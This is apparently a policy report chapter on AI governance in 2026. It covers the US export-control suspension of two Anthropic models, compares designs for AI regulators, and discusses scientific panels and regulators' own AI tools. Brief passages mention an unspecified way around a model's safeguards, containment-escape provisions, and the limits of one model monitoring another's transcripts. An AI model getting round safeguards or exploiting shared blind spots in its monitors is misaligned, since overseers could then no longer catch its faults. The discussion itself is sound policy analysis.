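When a government has no rule ready, it may have to improvise. President Trump's order of 2 June 2026 on voluntary testing gave the government up to 30 days with a new model before its release. Lobbying had reportedly cut this from 90 days, according to Chatham House's *The US government’s latest U-turn on Anthropic’s Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026). A week after the order, Anthropic released Fable 5, a less powerful version of Mythos 5 with stronger safeguards against use in hacking.

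At 5:21 p.m. on Friday 12 June, Anthropic received a letter from the Commerce Department requiring a licence before any foreign national, anywhere in the world, could access either model. This included Anthropic's own foreign employees. Anthropic could not separate foreign users from Americans at such short notice, so it shut off both models for everyone. They stayed offline for 18 days, according to Rasser (2026) in *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down*.

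The letter did not explain the danger in detail. Anthropic said in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) that it believed the government had learned of a way to get around Fable's safeguards. The company said it had seen a demonstration, which turned up a few minor, already known software flaws that other public models could also find. A senior official quoted in *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models* (Lawrence, 2026) instead blamed the company's response to the government's concerns. Outsiders could not judge between these accounts because the government did not publish its evidence.

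On 26 June the department let selected American organisations use Mythos 5. On 30 June it withdrew the controls altogether, and Fable 5 returned the next day. The Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick, cited an evaluation of the risks "now presented" by the models, according to Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*. This wording suggests that something had changed but doesn't specify what it was.

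The legal basis was weak. The department used an "is informed" letter, a confidential notice telling one company that it needs a licence for certain exports. Such letters normally concern particular buyers, such as Chinese firms that may be linked to weapons programmes. The department cited a section of the regulations that deals with military intelligence users in countries such as China and Russia, but the order covered foreign nationals from every country.

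It is also doubtful that a person who types a question into a chatbot has received an export. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) points out that the department had advised companies in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that using software over the internet did not count, and that Congress was considering a bill to give it the power to control such use. The department's best reply is probably that users can copy some of a model's abilities by asking it a huge number of questions and training another model on the answers. But the *Harvard Law Review* essay notes that the regulations exclude software in its finished, machine-readable form, even though a skilled engineer can sometimes reconstruct the original code from it. An Anthropic customer with staff in Canada sued on 23 June, and the government withdrew the order a week later.

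Meyer and Sitaraman's *Presidential Regulation* (2025) described this way of governing before it was applied to AI. Presidents increasingly regulate the economy through their powers over foreign affairs, national security and emergencies, where courts seldom question their decisions. Meyer and Sitaraman find the results less transparent, less accountable and less stable than laws or ordinary agency rules. Ramzanali and Lenhart apply this criticism to the June controls. A reviewer for Jotwell, a journal about legal scholarship, thinks the main cause is Congress's declining interest and capacity, an explanation that fits the AI bills that never reached a vote.

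The order's speed was an advantage. The government acted within days of Fable's release, while the AI Act took years. The order was also easy to undo. In the decision model, *m* was 18 days instead of ten years, so the government could reasonably act on a lower probability of harm than a permanent rule would require. If the method of getting around the safeguards had been as dangerous as officials feared, waiting a year for evidence would have been absurd.

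But the order was poorly suited to the danger it seems to have been meant to address. An American criminal could have used the same method, and a foreign security team that used Mythos to repair its own systems lost access along with everyone else. The EU received an offer of access in early June after weeks of negotiation, then lost it within days. Chatham House argues that shutting out allies and foreign safety institutes weakens the shared evidence that governments would need in a crisis. An emergency measure should ideally provide time to learn, but this one excluded some of the people best able to help with that.

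The public also learned little from the order. Without published reasons, outsiders cannot tell whether it prevented an attack or needlessly interrupted the work of millions of people, and the next official who faces the same choice has no record to consult. Companies could not plan for the order either. The Cato Institute (2026) complained that almost nobody had foreseen the use of export controls, even though AI companies had been discussing their models' risks with the administration. *Silicon Valley paid to kill AI regulation* (Constantin, 2026) cites a Politico report that executives who had backed deregulation now considered the improvised crackdown worse than anything President Biden had proposed.

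The order is no longer in force, but the threat of another remains. The Center for American Progress argues that every future model faces this threat after the action against Anthropic, which makes the testing programme voluntary in name only. In October Emil Michael, a senior Pentagon official, said that export controls could keep AI companies in line, as Stan (2026) reported in *Emil Michael says export controls can keep AI labs in line*.

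A statute could keep the speed and remove some of these faults. It could let an official suspend a model immediately but require written reasons within a few days, with secret details going to a court or a congressional committee. The suspension would end after two or three weeks unless that court or committee extended it. Anthropic said in its statement that the government should be able to block unsafe releases under a clear legal process, so at least one developer might support such a law.

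The administration still had not published its testing framework by mid-October, when Conner (2026) asked in *The Many Open Questions* which models it covers and who may read it. A small developer that hasn't seen the framework can't tell whether its next model needs the government's approval.

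## Who should regulate: agencies, industry bodies and scientific panels

When the US government wanted to stop two AI models in June 2026, it turned to export controls, because no federal agency had the job of deciding whether a model was safe to release. To create a body with that job, Congress would have to choose who employs the experts, who pays them and who can overrule them. The main proposals differ on these choices.

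| Proposal | Who writes the technical rules | Who pays | How it could fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| New expert agency | Civil servants | Taxpayers, or companies through fees | Low pay, political interference |
| Industry body under a public supervisor | The body's own staff, with the supervisor's approval | The industry | Members weaken the rules that bind them |
| Licensed private regulators | Competing firms that must meet public targets | The developers who hire them | Firms compete by being lenient |
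| Scientific panel | Nobody, since the panel only advises | Governments | Officials ignore the advice |

### What experts cost

A public body that checks a frontier developer's work has to hire from the same small group of people as the developer. Thomas (2026), in *Designing a FINRA for Frontier AI*, suggests that a very good AI engineer costs about $1 million a year. The main pay scale for US civil servants stops just below $200,000. At Thomas's rate, hiring ten engineers would use the entire $10 million budget of CAISI, the federal testing centre, and leave no money for computers.

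Some experts will work in government for much less than AI developers pay. Britain's AISI has advertised technical posts at up to about £145,000 and still had more than 100 technical staff in 2025. It can offer them access to unreleased models and some influence over policy. Much regulatory work doesn't need a top engineer. A lawyer, for example, can check whether a developer published its safety framework on time. But finding a dangerous ability that the developer's own testers missed takes people about as good as those testers.

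CAISI has also had trouble keeping a director. In *A FINRA for AI?*, Fortune's Kahn (2026) reports that Chris Fall resigned in July after about three months, and that the administration had replaced its original choice, Colin Burns, over his past work for Anthropic. Turning away developers' former staff avoids a conflict of interest, but it also excludes nearly everyone who has helped build a frontier model.

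### A new expert agency

Programmers call shortcuts that make software harder to change later "technical debt". Ramzanali and Lenhart argue that the US has built up a similar "regulatory debt" by governing technology with laws written for other industries and purposes. The June export controls are a recent example, but Ramzanali and Lenhart trace most of the debt to Congress's earlier failure to properly regulate the markets in personal data, cloud computing and search engines on which AI companies depend. They want Congress to set up an expert agency that would enforce rules on safety testing and transparency, encourage competition, and protect data from surveillance and theft.

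A permanent agency could shorten the lag because it could update technical details without a new law each time. It could also connect facts that separate offices now hold. If forty banks ran their refund agents on one model, the same staff could examine the model's test results, the banks' lack of alternative suppliers and the customer data the model receives.

Regulatory debt explains the June episode well, since the Commerce Department had to stretch export rules to cover a chatbot. It explains other cases less well, because broad old laws sometimes let officials act sooner than a new agency could. The FTC subpoenaed two developers under a general ban on unfair and deceptive practices, and Italy stopped ChatGPT within months under its data protection law.

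Passing the law would also take time, and more industries would have a reason to oppose an agency with a wide remit. Thomas thinks a new independent agency would be the hardest option to get through Congress and could take years to set up. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau opened faster than that, in July 2011, a year after Congress created it. But in February 2025 its acting director told staff to stop nearly all their work. The president can now remove the heads of independent agencies at will, so an AI agency would probably change direction with each administration.

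Fees could ease the shortage of money. Since 1992 drug companies have paid the Food and Drug Administration to review their products, and in return the agency aims to meet set deadlines. It hired many more reviewers, and typical review times fell by roughly half within about a decade. The political scientist Daniel Carpenter and colleagues later found that drugs approved just before a deadline were more likely to have serious safety problems, though the agency's staff disputed the data. If Carpenter is right, an AI agency could safely charge developers fees but should be wary of promising them deadlines in return.

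### An industry body modelled on FINRA

The Financial Industry Regulatory Authority, or FINRA, is a private organisation that writes and enforces rules for American stockbrokers. The brokers pay for it, and the Securities and Exchange Commission supervises it. In July 2026 Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, proposed a similar body for frontier AI. Developers would fund it, and its board would include independent technical experts and people from the open-source community. At first, developers would voluntarily submit models for testing up to 30 days before release. Once the tests had proved effective, passing them could become a condition of selling a model in the US.

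Hassabis wanted the body running "before year-end", according to Axios' *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog* (2026). It could coordinate an industry-wide slowdown if models became too dangerous, according to The Next Web's *Demis Hassabis wants a Wall Street-style referee for AI*. This coordination would help because each developer says it can't safely slow down alone, and an ordinary agency might not provide it. But rivals who agree to hold back their products risk breaking competition law, so they would probably need an exemption from Congress.

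Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, quickly endorsed the plan, and Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk both called it thoughtful. David Sacks, formerly the administration's AI adviser, preferred it to direct government regulation. Bloomberg reported that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had helped draw up a version under the SEC. According to Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026), the heads of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind all want outsiders to test frontier models before public release. *AI's biggest rivals converge on AI regulation* (Constantin, 2026) reports that they disagree about how large a part Washington should play.

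FINRA's record is mixed. Kahn cites a former enforcement chief who said that some large brokerages find it cheaper to pay an occasional fine of several million dollars than to obey the rules. FINRA also gained the power to label high-risk brokerages as "restricted", but it did not apply the label to any in the first year. The consulting firm SLCG found at least 13 that seemed to deserve it. SLCG advises law firms that handle securities cases, so it has some interest in finding fault, though it used public records that anyone can check.

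Ramzanali and Lenhart's more basic objection is that an AI body would have no federal law to enforce comparable to the laws FINRA enforces, which Congress passed over nearly a century. The SEC also has to approve FINRA's work. Better Markets, an advocacy group they cite, doubts that FINRA polices brokers adequately even with the SEC's backing, and expects an AI version without such backing to do worse. The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio accepts voluntary tests at first for practical reasons, but wants a precise timetable for making them compulsory. Hassabis's condition that the tests first prove effective does not specify who would decide whether they had.

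Thomas, who proposed an industry body in April, tries to meet these objections through its design. Independent governors would outnumber industry governors, as they do at FINRA by 12 to 10. A public supervisor could demand a rule on a given subject by a deadline, and write the rule itself if the body's answer was inadequate. Suppliers of computing power would pay a levy, which would make the body less dependent on any one developer. A 0.1% levy on $300 billion of annual spending would raise $300 million a year, thirty times CAISI's budget. The body could then pay engineers what developers pay them.

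One of these safeguards requires new governors to win majority support from both the industry group and the independent group. This is meant to produce governors whom everyone respects, but it also lets developers keep out anyone they expect to be strict. The supervisor would have to recognise a weak rule to replace it, so the plan would still need public experts. Thomas would build the supervisor from part of CAISI, because the SEC lacks the expertise and the security clearances to judge tests of cyber or biological threats. On CAISI's present budget, the supervisor would be reviewing proposals from an organisation many times richer.

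### Licensed private regulators

Gillian Hadfield, a legal scholar, and Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, propose that several private regulators compete. *Legal Infrastructure for Transformative AI Governance* (Hadfield, 2026) describes this "regulatory market". The government would set a result that AI companies must achieve. For example, a model must not make it easier for a terrorist group to develop a biological weapon than existing tools do. Licensed private firms would work out which tests and precautions achieve that result. Every developer would have to hire one of these firms and follow its requirements, and the government would withdraw the licence of any firm whose methods fail.

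Hadfield expects competition among licensed private regulators to attract investment in testing and monitoring technology, which is still primitive. Competition could also shorten the regulatory lag, since a firm can change its tests as soon as models change. With four or five licensed firms, a government could credibly threaten to close one, whereas the SEC could hardly close FINRA, which has no competitor, without leaving brokers unregulated.

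The plan depends on the government being able to see whether a firm is achieving the result. Suppose the government will tolerate a failure rate of *r* and examines *n* independent cases without finding a failure. It can be 95% confident that the true rate is below *r* if

(1 − *r*)^*n* ≤ 0.05

Showing with 95% confidence that a failure rate is below a small value *r* takes about 3/*r* trials without a failure. A random sample of 300 refused refunds with no mistakes is enough to show that no more than 1% of refusals are mistakes. American roads have roughly one death for every 80 million miles driven, so a fleet of driverless cars would need to travel about 240 million miles without a death to show that it was safer. To be equally sure that a firm's methods allow less than one catastrophe in 20 years, the government would have to wait 60 years without one.

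A regulatory market would therefore work much better for problems with refunds than for the risk of biological weapons. When disasters are rare, officials would have to judge the firms' tests instead of their results, which requires much of the technical knowledge that the plan was meant to make unnecessary. Hadfield accepts that the government would need technical staff, but thinks it would need fewer or different staff than if it regulated developers directly.

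Private regulators might also depend too much on their customers. If five frontier developers shared three regulators, a regulator that lost one customer could lose half its income. Hadfield replies that a lenient regulator risks losing its licence, and with it all its customers. Credit rating agencies faced a similar risk before 2008, because they could lose their official status. Issuers of mortgage securities chose and paid the agencies, which gave top ratings to many securities that later failed, yet none of the three largest agencies lost that status.

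The register of frontier models that Hadfield proposes would be easier to start. Developers would tell the government, in confidence, how much computing power and data they had used, what tests they had run and what dangers they knew of. Businesses would have to check that a model was registered before buying access to it, so officials could halt most commercial use by suspending its registration. The staff who read these filings could later form the core of an agency. But officials could misuse the power to suspend, so a register would need published reasons for suspensions and quick review, both of which the June export controls lacked.

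### The federal bills of 2026

The main bills in Congress combine private evaluators with a federal department. The FRONTIER Act took its rules for frontier developers from the longer Trahan-Obernolte draft of June, according to *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House* (Baeza Garcia, 2026). The lawyer Charlie Bullock thought the June draft was the best federal plan for frontier safety so far, but concluded in *Congress Should Do Something* (Bullock, 2026) that it would do more harm than good as written because it would override so much state law.

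On 16 October Politico published a confidential draft bill that Anthropic had been showing to congressional offices. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026), evaluators would register with the Commerce Department and assess developers periodically. Developers could pay the evaluators, but not for a favorable result. An evaluator who found an imminent danger would have 72 hours after finishing the assessment to report it. The government could block a model only if it posed a foreseeable and imminent risk of catastrophe, a term the draft defines much as California's SB 53 does.

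Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, compares the draft with the FRONTIER Act.

| | FRONTIER Act | Anthropic's draft |
|---|---|---|
| Outside evaluators | Must meet standards and hold a licence | Certify themselves |
| State laws on frontier AI, such as California's | Overridden | Overridden, and states and their courts could not suspend a model over catastrophic risk |
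| Security, escapes from containment and automated AI research | Weaker provisions | Stronger provisions |

Self-certified evaluators would probably compete to offer the cheapest and least troublesome audit, as Bullock warned. The Commerce Department could never set standards for evaluators or define what makes a model safe enough, and the states would have lost their own laws. If the rules proved too weak, only Congress, the slowest part of the American system, could strengthen them.

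To block a model, the department would have to persuade a federal court, which would decide without deferring to the department or to the evaluators. The court would have to consider how an order would harm the developer, its users and the public. Nathan Calvin of Encode, an AI safety group, pointed out that the draft does not also require the court to consider the harm from leaving the model available.

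Anthony Cimino, who leads Anthropic's work with the federal government, answered that the draft translated earlier proposals for a few offices and left out some things the company wants. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*, replies that circulating a bill shows what a company would settle for. Cimino also called the wording on state laws "not precise enough", and the company promised to revise it, according to Stanciuc (2026) in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*.

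There is a good case for involving a court, since a judge would have asked for the evidence that the government never published in June. But the draft requires a hearing before the order, so a dangerous model could stay in use while lawyers argued. The word "imminent" is also a problem. It fits a cyberattack that is already under way, but not a model that its developer is about to publish for download, because the damage might come months later, when nobody could recall the model.

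The Senate worked on a separate bill sponsored by Amy Klobuchar, a Democrat, and the Republicans Ted Cruz and John Thune, the majority leader. In September, *Bipartisan AI safety bill gains momentum on the Hill* (Gold, 2026) reported that it was the only bill with a chance of passing before 2027. The senators came close to introducing it, but disagreements with Anthropic put it on hold, according to a Punchbowl report relayed by Newsquawk. If that is accurate, a regulated company's view carried great weight even with senators who wanted a law. Newsquawk also reported that the administration's AI task force had agreed to set an end-of-month deadline for developers to hire outside safety auditors. That would be far sooner than in Illinois, where compulsory audits start in 2028. But Congress has passed no law to enforce the deadline, so a company that missed it might face only informal pressure.

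### AI as a fourth actor

Parra-Orlandoni and colleagues think all such proposals rest on a mistaken view of AI. Laws treat AI as a product, a platform or infrastructure, and each covers only part of what it does. They propose treating some AI systems as a fourth kind of actor in society, beside people, states and enterprises. A system counts as an actor if others have to plan around it, they treat its outputs as decisions, and they can't easily bypass it. A bank that freezes an account because fraud-detection software flagged it is responding to such an actor. They then ask how much each actor holds of five kinds of power.

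| Power | What it controls | How AI can exercise it |
|---|---|---|
| Economic | Money, work and resources | Buying and selling on a company's behalf |
| Epistemic | Data and what counts as fact | Sorting, interpreting and generating information |
| Narrative | How people understand events | Choosing which posts and stories spread |
| Authoritative | Decisions that people accept as legitimate | Recommending a diagnosis that a doctor follows |
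| Physical | Movement, force and access to places | Running robots or infrastructure |

Officials would monitor how these powers shift and decide in advance what would trigger intervention. A trigger could be a number, such as a measure of market concentration, or a sign that people can no longer challenge decisions. Central bodies would take on more authority when a danger threatened the whole system, and return some to lower levels when central rules became too rigid. This arrangement is modeled on the US constitution, which divides power between the federal government and the states. Central bodies could subpoena companies and ban AI from decisions such as criminal sentencing, and local communities could refuse to have an AI system in their area.

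A concentration trigger, which brings in a regulator when many institutions rely on the same model, could cover cases that ordinary product rules miss. If one model came to handle refund disputes at forty of a country's fifty banks, a national regulator could step in even though every bank had passed its own checks.

The other triggers are much harder to use. Economists can calculate market concentration, but there is no unit for epistemic power, and Parra-Orlandoni and colleagues set no threshold for it. Moving authority between levels is difficult too. Congress spent much of 2026 arguing over whether federal rules should displace state ones, and it seems unlikely that this authority would pass back and forth whenever an index changed. Parra-Orlandoni and colleagues acknowledge a related danger they call "governance theater", where committees multiply and decisions stall.

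Calling AI an actor could also blur human responsibility. A bank might tell a customer that the AI agent made the decision, as if that settled who should pay. Society treats companies as actors too, but a court can seize a company's assets and shareholders can dismiss its directors, whereas an AI model has no assets or directors. Parra-Orlandoni and colleagues say their claim concerns how AI functions and doesn't make it a legal person, and they concede that it doesn't settle who is accountable for harm. Most of their remedies place duties on people and organisations. For example, anyone who deploys a powerful AI system would owe a legal duty to the people it affects. That rule is sensible, but a legislature could pass it without deciding that AI is an actor.

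Their own example of the British housing benefit tool shows the risk. The tool used no machine learning, and council staff did catch its mistakes, yet the example is presented as a case of authority handed to an AI system, with staff relying on its opaque outputs. Describing the tool as the main actor draws attention away from the officials who kept using it.

### Scientific panels

Monitoring AI across a whole society would require measurements that most people trust. In August 2025 the UN General Assembly created an Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, and in February 2026 it appointed 40 members over the objections of the United States. The panel's main task is to summarize the research each year, and its first summary is due in time for a July 2026 meeting in Geneva. The panel is not allowed to recommend particular policies. It also can't make developers hand over data, so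 it has to rely mostly on what companies and researchers publish. Its summaries can still help governments that have no AI experts of their own.

The EU's panel of 60 experts, appointed in June 2026, is more closely linked to enforcement. Under the AI Act, it can send the AI Office a "qualified alert" if it suspects that a general-purpose model poses a concrete risk across the EU. The office can then demand documents or evaluate the model, but the Act does not require it to do so. Panel members must be independent of AI developers, which protects their judgement but also means that few of them will have inside knowledge of the newest models.

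The International AI Safety Report, which Bengio chairs, has the longest record. Full editions appeared in 2025 and 2026, with two shorter updates in between because the field was moving too fast for a single yearly report. The report gives officials in many countries a common summary of the evidence, though it is hard to identify a rule that exists because of it.

Panels in other fields suggest that the link to a decision matters more than the quality of the science. The UN's climate panel took about eight years to complete its latest full round of reports, and governments can ignore its findings. Under the treaty that protects the ozone layer, by contrast, expert panels review the evidence at least every four years, and governments can then vote to tighten the limits on chemicals already listed. The vote binds every member, without negotiations for a new treaty. Four years would be far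 too long for AI, but the EU could copy the principle by requiring the AI Office to answer each alert in public within, say, 30 days.

### AI tools for regulators

Regulators can also use AI themselves to do more with a small staff. In 2017 an SEC official said that the agency's algorithms were about five times better than chance at finding language in investment advisers' filings that might deserve an investigation. Johnson, Levine and Toffel (2023) studied inspections by the US workplace safety agency, which had chosen some of its targets at random. They estimated in hindsight that the agency could have prevented about twice as many serious injuries if it had used machine learning to choose workplaces.

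The gains may not appear in practice. In a trial in an American city's inspections department, Glaeser and colleagues gave restaurant inspectors rankings from two algorithms, one simple and one sophisticated. Both algorithms predicted violations considerably better than the inspectors did, but the inspectors' decisions did not improve, because they often overrode the rankings, partly to pursue the department's other aims. An agency may need to change how its staff work before better predictions improve its decisions.

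AI is most useful for inspection when there is too much for people to read, such as the agent transcripts that METR and Anthropic searched after the incidents of 2026. But if the inspecting model has the same blind spot as the model it inspects, as could happen when Claude reviews Claude, a longer search won't find the fault.

Most of the best tools come from the companies that regulators would be inspecting. Under a normal contract, OpenAI could in principle learn from an agency's requests what the agency was looking for, and it could withdraw or change the tool during an investigation. The government can also interrupt access, as it did in June. A model's safeguards could easily block requests from an inspector studying a cyberattack or a biological threat. Fortune reported that Hugging Face turned to a Chinese model during the July attack because the restrictions on American models hindered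 its defence, according to Kahn.

Parra-Orlandoni and colleagues recommend publicly owned AI, so that states don't depend entirely on companies. Training a frontier model would cost far more than most regulators' budgets, but an agency could run a downloadable model on its own computers and keep its questions private. That model would usually be somewhat less capable than a frontier model, and the agency would have to check it for faults too. Contracts with at least two rival developers would be a cheaper precaution.

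An agency can measure how much its tool misses, whichever tool it picks. A financial regulator could hide 100 complaints about a known fraud among the letters its software screens. If the software finds 80, it probably misses about a fifth of similar cases. Some of the staff would still have to read letters, because the test is weak evidence of how well the software finds frauds that nobody has thought of.
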